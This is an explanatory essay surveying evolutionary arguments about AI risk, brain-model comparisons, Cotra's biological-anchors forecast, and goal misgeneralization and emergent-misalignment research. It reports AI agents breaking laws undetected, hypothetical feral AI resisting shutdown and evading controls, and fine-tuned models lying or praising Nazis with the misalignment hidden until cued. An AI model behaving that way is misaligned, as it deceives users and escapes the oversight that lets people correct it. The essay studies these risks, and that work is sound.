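His example from business is a pair of agents, one told never to break the law and the other told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will tend to earn more. Suppose that each kind starts with half the market, and that on average customers make two copies of each law-abiding agent and three of each law-breaking one. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of selection, gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. If later versions keep their predecessors' traits exactly, it is

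change in average = Cov(w, z) / average of w.

Here w is the number of copies an agent leaves, z is 1 for an agent that breaks the law and 0 for one that doesn't, and Cov(w, z) measures how much they vary together. The covariance is 0.25 and the average number of copies is 2.5, so the law-breakers' share rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. After ten rounds it is over 98%. No engineer has to want this outcome, and a developer who builds only law-abiding agents does not prevent it.

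### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions cover selection by people as well as blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Dog breeding meets them, and breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs because dogs that bit people were unlikely to have puppies. They argue that Hendrycks starts with a definition broad enough to include breeding but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

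Suppose, using the same illustrative figures, that inspectors find half of the law-breaking agents and withdraw them before anyone copies them. Each law-breaker then leaves 1.5 copies on average, fewer than its rival's two, and the law-breakers' share falls from 50% to 43%. Their share grows only if inspectors catch fewer than one in three.

Breeders call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich use the word in the same way for AI. Domestication does not guarantee safety, because the result depends on what the breeders want. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

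Hendrycks expects competition to make companies poor breeders of AI, as they hand over more decisions to it and check fewer results. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies and countries competed. Passengers wanted safe flights, regulators imposed standards, and an airline that neglected security could go bankrupt, as Pan Am did after one of its planes was bombed over Lockerbie in 1988. They admit that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that its developers understand it less well. But they point out that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding genes. Those farmers sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, which is evidence that opaque methods lead to nasty surprises, but not that they lead to selfishness.

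The comparison with aviation has a weakness that Boudry and Friederich do not stress. Airlines cannot hide a crash, so passengers and regulators know which ones to avoid. But an AI agent that breaks the law without getting caught leaves its customers satisfied, so selection by customers will favour it.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, which the Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces in part, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think both could go wrong. Breeding animals for milk or wool did not affect whether people could control the animals, but developers breed AI for intelligence, and people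 stay in control by being more intelligent.

Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. But chess programs improve only at chess, which does not help them recognise or escape a test, while a general-purpose agent's improvements might help it do so.

Müller and colleagues also argue that as AI systems become more complex, people can increasingly judge them only by their behaviour, which may not reveal rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. Companies could then keep copying the system for a long time. This is a good argument that breeding can produce unsafe AI, but not that it tends to produce selfish AI.

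They also object that no single breeder is in charge, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Boudry answers that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops with no central plan, and that having many breeders makes it less likely that all AI will develop in one direction. If some people breed models to spread spam or attack computers, the harm still comes from what those people want. This reply preserves the distinction between breeding and blind selection, but that distinction may not matter to the people such a model harms.

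### AI that goes feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that if AI systems copied themselves without human control, varied, and competed for computing power, selection would probably favour those that preserved themselves and resisted being switched off. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a magazine version of Boudry's argument, calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish creatures and says it works in computers as well as in living things.

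Experimental evidence for this comes from Tierra, a system the biologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. He filled a computer's memory with short programs that copied themselves, made occasional errors and competed for space and processing time. The system began with a program 80 instructions long. Soon parasites of 45 instructions appeared, which Ray had not designed or chosen. They had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead.

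Müller and his co-authors think that current research is getting closer to this, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent rewrites itself and the system saves promising versions for further rounds. Boudry read the original study and found that success depended on how well each version did on coding tests that people had chosen. He considers this still a form of breeding, and he seems right, because a version could spread only by doing well on those tests.

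Boudry thinks the real disagreement is over whether AI is already getting close to blind selection. The two sides also differ over what would happen if AI escaped. Müller and his co-authors compare attempts to remove feral AI with antibiotics. Any treatment that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and imperfect controls on AI would similarly favour the versions best at evading them. Boudry accepts this but expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders. One of his readers added that feral dogs have not turned back into wolves, so AI that people had bred to be docile might stay fairly docile after escaping. How long it stayed docile would depend on the number of generations, and programs can go through generations far faster than dogs.

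### A society of agents

All these arguments concern populations of separate AI systems. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) think that the important new agent will be a society of many AI systems and people, not a single mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of joining minds. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member could. For example, a Sumerian scribe who recorded grain did not understand the economy his accounts helped to run.

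They see the same pattern inside language models. Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, often write out their working as a debate in which different voices question and correct each other. These debates appeared even though developers had rewarded only correct answers. When researchers encouraged the debates, the models did better on hard problems. An agent can also "fork" by starting copies of itself, giving each a part of the task and combining the results.

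James Evans also co-wrote the *Science* article that called large models cultural technologies and denied that they were agents. The two positions are compatible if the agency lies in the arrangement, as it does in a company, rather than in the model alone. But his newer paper also describes individual agents that split themselves and assign work, which goes further than the *Science* article.

One difficulty is that copies of a model are less varied than a group of people. Suppose that three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of them will be right

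0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

or about 78% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Forked agents share weights and therefore many blind spots. Some of their errors still vary from one attempt to the next, so a vote can help, but a society of copies will usually gain less than the comparison with human institutions suggests.

Evans and colleagues also add AI to the "major transitions" in evolution that Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith described in 1995. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) explains that in many of these transitions, things that could once reproduce alone became able to do so only as parts of something larger. For example, complex cells probably began when a bacterium came to live inside another microbe, and the bacterium's descendants can no longer live outside cells.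 Critics complained that the original list of eight transitions lacked a unifying principle, and many biologists now reserve "major transition" for the appearance of a new kind of individual on which natural selection can act.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes transitions in individuality from changes in how information is stored and passed on. Language and writing are examples of the second, and AI so far looks like another. A company can copy a model without copying the society around it, and people do not need AI to have children. Under the stricter definition, which counts only transitions in individuality, no transition has happened yet.

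Biology also doesn't settle what would follow if a new transition occurred. Evans and colleagues predict a mixed society that people can govern through institutions, with AI systems in defined roles that check each other, like a judge and jury. Szathmáry, who helped to invent the framework, warns in the HUN-REN release that a new transition could leave AI dominating or replacing humans. They disagree about who would control the larger unit, which can't be inferred from earlier transitions. Having many agents doesn't provide protection by itself, since the OpenAI systems that attacked Hugging Face were a group.

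### Humans and gorillas

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the fear of domination the "gorilla problem". Humans and gorillas share an ancestor that lived about ten million years ago, and gorillas' survival now depends on what humans do. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their own future alongside machines much more intelligent than themselves. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, used the same example in a 2015 radio interview. He said intelligence explains human power over other animals, and more intelligent machines could likewise have power over humans.

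The comparison with gorillas is most useful for showing that serious harm does not require hostility. People cleared forests for farms and mines, hunted gorillas for meat and spread diseases to them. Gorillas lost most of their habitat, although hardly anyone wanted to destroy them. A powerful AI could similarly harm people as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

The gorilla argument also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that machines can have more of. Notes from the Circus objects that serious definitions differ. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, while Bostrom has used the word for skill at finding means to an end. A system could be far ahead of people on one measure and behind on the other. Bostrom's definition suits the gorilla argument better, because finding effective means to many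 ends is at least close to having power. With that definition, the argument needs evidence about planning, persuasion and acquiring resources in the face of opposition, for which general test scores are a poor substitute.

Another assumption is that intelligence made humans dominant. No single person is clever enough to decide the fate of gorillas. Boudry and Friederich attribute human dominance to collective intelligence, which fits Pope's account of knowledge building up over generations. Their explanation weakens the idea that one brilliant machine would automatically take over. It offers less reassurance about large numbers of machines, because AI systems start with much of humanity's written knowledge and companies can run many copies at once.

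Gorillas also had no part in making humans. They never tested early humans, chose which ones could reproduce, or decided what they could access. People do all of this with AI, and, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a capable system has little power until somebody grants it some or it finds a way to take it. Boudry concedes that humans wiped out many large animals, an exception to his rule that predators rarely eliminate their prey. He thinks feral AI would differ because it would have to compete with AI systems that were still on our side, but that defence works only if people can tell which systems those are.

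## How predictions based on the brain have turned out

The comparison with gorillas is about a future nobody can observe yet, but some comparisons with the brain have led to predictions that researchers can already check. Many neuroscientists expected networks that learn the same tasks as brains to end up working like brains. Forecasters have also used the brain's computing power to estimate when human-level AI will arrive, and the best-known of these forecasts is old enough to compare with progress so far.

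### How to calculate a brain score

A brain score measures how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. Suppose researchers scan a woman's brain while she reads 1,000 sentences, and want to explain the activity of one small region. They give the same sentences to a language model and note the activity of its units for each one. They then do the following:

1. Using 800 of the sentences, they find the weighted sum of the model's activity that comes closest to the recorded responses. This is called a linear map.
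2. They apply the same weights to the other 200 sentences and measure the correlation between the predictions and the recordings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Suppose it is 0.3.
3. They correct for noise. The same sentence never produces exactly the same recording twice, so no model could reach 1. If repeated recordings suggest that the best possible correlation is 0.5, the brain score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

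Some researchers square the correlations to get the share of variation the model explains (0.36 here), so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

The linear map can combine thousands of units in any proportions. A high score therefore shows that the model's activity contains information related to the brain's response, but not that particular units correspond to particular neurons or that the model and the brain arrive at the information in the same way.

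### Vision

Daniel Yamins and colleagues used this method in 2014 to study how monkeys recognise objects. They recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, while the monkeys looked at thousands of pictures. They also trained a convolutional network, whose layout was modelled on the cat's visual cortex, to name objects. After accounting for noise, they found that the network's last layer predicted about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Across many candidate networks, those that recognised objects better also tended to predict the neurons' responses better.

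This was a success for the idea that training makes networks brain-like, because the network had learned only to name objects, not to imitate neurons. But the trend did not last. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that the most accurate image classifiers had become worse at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex. Networks apparently became more like the brain as they went from poor to fairly good at the task, then improved further through methods the brain does not use.

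### Language

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. The best models came close to the maximum score on some of the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to score higher, and the team concluded that the brain's language system may also work by predicting words. Some models with random weights also did well, and the team suggested that the design of a transformer might be somewhat brain-like even before training.

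Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found a simpler explanation for how well language models had predicted these recordings. Earlier studies had divided the sentences at random between fitting and testing, so if sentence 5 of a passage was in the test set, sentences 4 and 6 were probably in the fitting set. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings regardless of what they say. Feghhi and colleagues built a feature that represented only how close together the sentences were in time, and it predicted the recordings better than the language models did.

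Keeping neighbouring sentences together removed this shortcut. On the main set of brain scans, untrained models then explained nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage already explained. Those two features, together with fixed representations of word meanings, also accounted for most of the trained models' score. Only a small remainder came from sentence structure and the way context changes a word's meaning. Most of the brain score therefore had little to do with the use of context, which is the main way a modern language model differs from a dictionary.

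*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. In all three languages, transformer activity predicted brain activity in the usual language areas and well beyond them. The researchers then tested two popular explanations for the match. If brains and models match because both predict words, the best-fitting layers should follow the pattern of surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is. If they match because both compress information, the best-fitting layers should follow the number of independent ways in which their activity varies. The best-fitting layers followed neither pattern. The researchers suggest instead that brains and models represent the meanings of words in similar, stable ways.

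Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set much stricter tests, using recordings from 30 people following natural speech, and no model passed them. A model had to predict the recordings better than deliberately meaningless substitutes, such as random numbers or the model's own activity shifted in time. Its pattern of matches across the brain had to resemble the pattern found between one brain and another. Removing one kind of information from the model had to worsen the predictions that should depend on it. The model's match with the recordings also had to come reasonably close to the level of agreement between brains.

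| Test | Results that looked positive under a looser rule | Results that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the recordings | 196 of 414 | 0 |
| Matching the pattern between brains | 1,224 of 2,304 | 0 |
| Removing one kind of information | 2,710 of 4,320 | 0 |

The table is good evidence that weak controls can produce many false positives, but weaker evidence that language models and brains have nothing in common. Only 35 of the 414 predictions had any positive correlation with the recordings, so the models were doing badly on these data before Jia applied the controls. In one of the three sets of recordings, real brains also failed the test of matching each other. Only artificial data with a planted signal passed all four tests. Jia accepts that the result does not settle whether language models could ever match brains.

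### The grid-cell dispute

A match between single units and single neurons would be stronger evidence than one that depends on a weighted mixture of thousands of units. Grid cells seemed to provide this stronger evidence. These neurons, in a region next to the hippocampus, fire when an animal crosses any of the evenly spaced points that form a triangular grid across the floor.

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to keep track of its position from its speed and direction, as an animal can do in the dark. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like activity. A simulated animal that used this network could take shortcuts it had not tried before. The result suggested that any system that learns to navigate might arrive at the brain's solution.

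Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this in 2022 by training more than 11,000 networks on similar tasks. Nearly 90% learned to track their position, but only about a tenth of those developed grids. The networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which represent particular locations. Grids appeared reliably only when researchers designed the simulated cells to be excited at the centre of their location and inhibited in a ring around it. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that real place cells do not respond this way, so earlier researchers had partly built in the result they reported as a discovery.

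Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built models of this kind, replied that their mathematical theory had already predicted which settings would produce grids, and that many of the 11,000 networks used settings in which nobody should have expected them. Their reply defends the theory, but it also implies that learning to navigate is not enough to produce grid cells. A network can navigate without them, and its likeness to the brain depends on choices that researchers made with the brain in mind.

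### A global workspace in language models

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains a "global workspace". In his theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously and in parallel, competing for access to a shared workspace that holds very little. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to all the other processes. Baars identified its contents with what a person is conscious of. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported signs of a global workspace in language models.

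Engineers designed transformers to share information widely, so finding that they do would not be surprising by itself. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers that every later layer can use. Competition for limited room is more distinctive, since nothing in the design obviously requires it. If training produced such a bottleneck, and changing its contents altered many unrelated abilities at once, the mechanism would be much closer to the one Baars described.

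Global workspace theory is also disputed as an account of the brain. It predicts a burst of activity when an image disappears from view. In 2025 a large collaboration that included supporters of rival theories published tests on 256 people and mostly failed to find that burst. Even a close match between the two mechanisms would show how information moves through a language model but would not settle Searle's question of whether a program can have a mind.

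### The words a child hears

Brains and language models differ most obviously in how much language they need. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens amount to roughly 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) made the same comparison for GPT-3. A person reading at normal speed would need about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. Llama 3's training text would take about 150,000 years.

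Children also learn from sight, sound, touch and conversation. Yann LeCun has argued that vision alone makes up the difference. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, so the total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is similar to the amount of text used to train a large language model. But blind children also learn to speak fluently, so this flood of visual data cannot be what makes a child's learning of language so efficient. Some of the efficiency probably comes from the start that genes give the brain, and some from talking with people who respond.

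The gap is smaller for grammar than for general ability. The best BabyLM models, trained on only 100 million words, did about as well as much larger models on some grammar tests, though they had learned far less about the world. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words also had a brain score close to that of models trained on much more. Brain scores therefore seem to stop rising long before models become very useful, which makes them a poor guide to how close AI is to human ability.

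### Cotra's biological anchors

Other researchers have compared how much computing brains and machines do, ignoring how either works. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a computer would need about ten trillion calculations a second to match a human brain, and expected strong AI by about 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but human-level AI did not follow.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made a much more careful attempt in 2020. She wanted to predict when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, which she defined as AI that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, then asked when somebody could afford it. Her central estimate for the brain's computing was 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, where a FLOP is a single operation such as adding or multiplying two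 numbers.

She used six comparisons with biology, called anchors. The lifetime anchor assumes that an AI can learn about as efficiently as a person. A person takes roughly a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, and

10¹⁵ FLOP a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI systems already needed far more experience than people to learn the same things. She also reasoned that if the amounts of computation that companies had already used were enough, somebody would have built transformative AI and made a fortune. She therefore lowered the odds of those amounts, which raised the median to 10²⁸.

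The evolution anchor covers all the computing in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Most of it was in tiny creatures. Cotra assumed 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm, 10⁴ FLOP a second. The total is

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three anchors start from the size of the brain and use the observed behaviour of artificial networks to work out the training required:

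training = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the computing the AI uses per second, which Cotra put at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the brain's. P is its number of weights, about 3 × 10¹⁴. H is the "effective horizon", the length of experience needed to tell whether a change has improved the system. It might be a second for predicting the next word, but months or years for getting better at learning new skills. With a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra's median, which combines a range of values for each input, is 10³⁸. She made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons because she did not know which was right.

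The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but replaces the number of weights with the number of bytes in the human genome, 750 million. Cotra doubted it because it made smaller feats look too cheap. She estimated that training an ordinary network to pick up new video games as quickly as a person would cost $200 million. If the size of a genome were all that mattered, the cost would be under $3 million, yet nobody had managed it.

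| Anchor | Median training computing (FLOP) | Probability Cotra gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (about 30 seconds) | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon (about a year) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

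Cotra combined these with her forecasts of prices, spending and better methods, and arrived at a median date of about 2050 (Cotra 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*). Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her estimates as a 10% chance by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the median moved to 2040 with less cautious assumptions and to 2090 with more cautious ones. Cotra warned when she posted the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux". By 2022 she had brought her own median forward to about 2040.

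### Why the forecast now looks too late

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He concluded that Cotra was right about a great deal, including the enormous spending on data centres, but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result.

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so reaching the middle of Cotra's range meant increasing computing by about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². Better methods count towards this too, because a method that halves the computing needed is as good as twice as many chips. The time required is

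years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth).

According to Alexander, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computing, meaning the computing used in training adjusted for better methods, would grow 3.6 times a year. It actually grew 10.7 times a year. The computing in the largest training runs grew 3.6 times a year, which matches Cotra's total only by coincidence, and better methods made that computing 3.0 times as effective each year. Cotra had expected methods to improve by only about 1.3 times a year, which leaves about 2.8 for computing itself. Cotra therefore underestimated the improvement in methods by more than the growth in computing.

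| Assumptions | Yearly growth | Years to gain a factor of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Both forecasts | 3.6 | 22 |
| Observed computing, forecast methods | 4.7 | 18 |
| Forecast computing, observed methods | 8.4 | 13 |
| Both observed | 10.7 | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the top row gives 2042 and the bottom row 2032. Cotra's own median was later than 2042, partly because she expected growth to slow. Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress removes nine of the ten years between the rows, which supports Alexander's diagnosis.

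Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from a single paper on image recognition. It found that by 2019 researchers could match the 2012 ImageNet winner with 44 times less computing, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because progress is easier on a narrow test with a clear score. Later work found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 network had become an easy one. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had pointed out in 2022 that she spent most of her time on the anchors and relatively little on the other inputs. Cotra herself had said that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

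Alexander adds that the choice of anchors hardly affected the result. Using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date as using all six. At the forecast rate of growth, a tenfold error in an anchor shifts the date by less than two years. But the anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, which corresponds to more than 23 years at that rate. The choice mattered little only because the extremes roughly cancelled out, and Alexander admits that this may have been luck.

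It is also too early to conclude that the anchors were right. Growth of 10.7 times a year for six years multiplies the computing used to train GPT-3 by about 1.5 million, to roughly 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. That is past the lifetime anchor's median, yet the world economy is not growing ten times as fast as before, which is modest evidence against that anchor. At the same rate, the largest training runs would reach the short-horizon median of 10³¹ in about two more years.

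Alexander thinks the short horizon is already ruled out, because current systems can do most tasks that take people seconds but are still not human-level AI. But Cotra's horizon measures the experience needed to judge a change during training, not the length of the tasks a system can do afterwards. She listed the possibility that skills learned over short horizons would carry over to longer ones. Language models are first trained to predict one token at a time, and some can now complete tasks that take people hours. This seems to favour the short horizon.

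When John Crox put the observed growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, it predicted AGI in 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion. That agreement does not test the forecast, and nobody will know how much computing AGI needs until somebody builds it.

### Whether the brain can date AI at all

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, had rejected the whole method. He argued that predicting human-level AI by counting the brain's operations makes no more sense than predicting it will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and computers use operations in such different ways. In terms of Hesse's causal condition, the amount of computing in a brain does not by itself produce intelligence, so it is a poor basis for predicting how much a machine will need.

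One reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* suggested that the brain's size could mislead forecasters, because a large brain may be a way to get the most out of scarce data. An animal can get more experience only by living longer or taking in information faster, and biology limits both. A 32-year-old has at least 100,000 synapses for every second of life, whereas the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was trained on over 200 tokens for every weight. A company that can buy more data might therefore match the brain with a much smaller network. This objection applies directly to the three anchors based on brain size, to which Cotra gave 65% of her probability.

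Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy's work on AI, answered critics in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but thought the method could still set a rough limit. If researchers had as much computing as evolution used, they could probably produce intelligence even without understanding it, and cleverer methods would only produce it sooner. This is a more modest use of biology, and Yudkowsky's comparison with electrical power doesn't refute it, since evolution did produce intelligence with the computing that nervous systems provided.

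However, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the estimate leaves out the environment. Animals evolved in a world that didn't have to be computed, but a researcher repeating the process would have to simulate the ground, the weather and the other animals, so the true limit could be much higher than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before Cotra's date because somebody would discover a better approach. Alexander replies that nobody has. Progress has come mostly from more computing power and steady improvements to existing methods, so although Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, the reason he gave has so far been wrong.

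A critic of Alexander's article thinks he too easily dismisses the discovery of long reasoning, which models have used since 2024. The critic estimates that GPT-5 used less than about ten times as much training computing as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. If so, much of the recent progress came from a change that Cotra's model did not measure. Alexander regards longer reasoning as important but too small to count as the new approach that Yudkowsky had in mind. Another reader defended Cotra by noting that developers pay for training once but pay for long reasoning every time someone uses the model, and that on hard tasks it can soon cost more than hiring a person.

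The same critic objects to Alexander's point that the extreme anchors cancel out. If an economist forecast that the economy might either vanish or grow 100,000-fold next year, few people would trust the sensible figure in the middle. Rough estimates work when each guess is close to the truth. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two will typically give an answer within a factor of five, because some are too high and others too low. There is no reason to expect similar accuracy from a calculation that depends on how many operations a nematode performs, if worms' nervous systems have no bearing on what it takes to train an AI.

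## Whether trained systems acquire goals nobody chose

According to the argument from evolution, training will produce goals that developers never intended. The dispute over whether AI systems are tools or agents depends partly on whether this is true. Even an accurate forecast of when AI will match people would not settle what such a system will try to do. Researchers have looked for unintended goals in game-playing agents and language models.

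### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Everything else varied, so the agent had to learn to play rather than memorise a route.

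The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the hazards, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, found that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels. But a character heading right often touches the coin by accident, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

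Langosco and his colleagues also tested what the agent was heading for by letting it pass through the end wall. It kept running right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the part of the system that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions just before the wall. Training had therefore produced two substitutes for the coin, "move right" and "reach the wall", in different parts of the same system.

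In another of their games, the agent collected keys and earned a reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Keys were scarce, much as calories were for early humans. When the researchers switched to levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

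These experiments are closer to the argument from evolution than most later ones because the scoring rule was correct and rewarded only coins and chests. The agent learned to pursue an easier substitute that worked just as well in training. When conditions changed, it kept its skill but missed the target. In most later studies, the developers demonstrated or rewarded bad behaviour, and the surprise was how far it spread. Langosco and colleagues compare their results to evolution themselves, citing food and love as human substitutes for having descendants. One of Pope's objections to the evolutionary argument does not apply to CoinRun, because the same trained network was used before and after the surroundings changed.

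Sceptics can point out how easy the problem was to fix. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. The fix was harder in a maze where the agent had learned to find cheese in the top right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area in training. In both cases the researchers knew which feature to vary, but a developer trying to teach honesty may not know what to vary.

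The experiment doesn't show that the agent was an inner optimiser, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. A network can learn to run right without searching through plans.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Language models begin by learning from human text, so they can go wrong in ways that a game-playing agent cannot. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the reported rate as roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.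 These rates depend heavily on which questions the researchers ask.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the study's most informative comparison, in which 6,000 examples of insecure code produced the effect but the same code presented as material for a security course mostly did not. The difference was the kind of person who would write the code, since someone who secretly gives a customer unsafe code is probably malicious and a teacher is not.

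Evolution produced human desires differently. A taste for sugar spread because it helped people survive, whereas nothing in Betley's training rewarded praise for Nazis. It seems more likely that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that the extra training pushed it towards the bad ones.

Measurements inside the networks support this. The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) identified a "toxic persona" pattern of activity that controlled the effect more strongly than any other. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened individual patterns of this kind in well-behaved models and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the origin of these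 patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that the relevant patterns were already in the model before the extra training. Blocking them during that training prevented the broad misbehaviour, and adding them to the untouched model produced it, which is evidence that the patterns cause it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's general ability to represent characters, so a change of character may not be the whole explanation. But a change of character fits these results much better than an evolved drive does, and it suits Karpathy's image of a ghost that imitates people.

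An imitated character can still do harm and may be hard to remove. Wang's team at OpenAI restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless training data, then asked questions with and without a reminder of the harmful part. They found that repairs like Wang's can hide the problem.

| Model and harmful share of its extra training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a reminder |
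|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 8.7% (a question about a fishing trip) |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% (answers formatted as code) |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% (answers formatted as code) |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Under 2.1% | 43.3% (answers formatted as code) |

With 10,000 harmless examples in their training, some models no longer misbehaved on the standard test but still did when prompts contained cues related to code. This partly answers an objection that *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports, that training on narrow data alone is a poor stand-in for real training, where harmful examples are diluted.

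People who warn about AI can fairly say that training produced tendencies nobody wanted and that ordinary tests missed them. Their critics can reply that the tendencies came from human writing and depended on small cues. A drive such as hunger also responds to cues, but it usually persists without them.

### Cheating with and without permission

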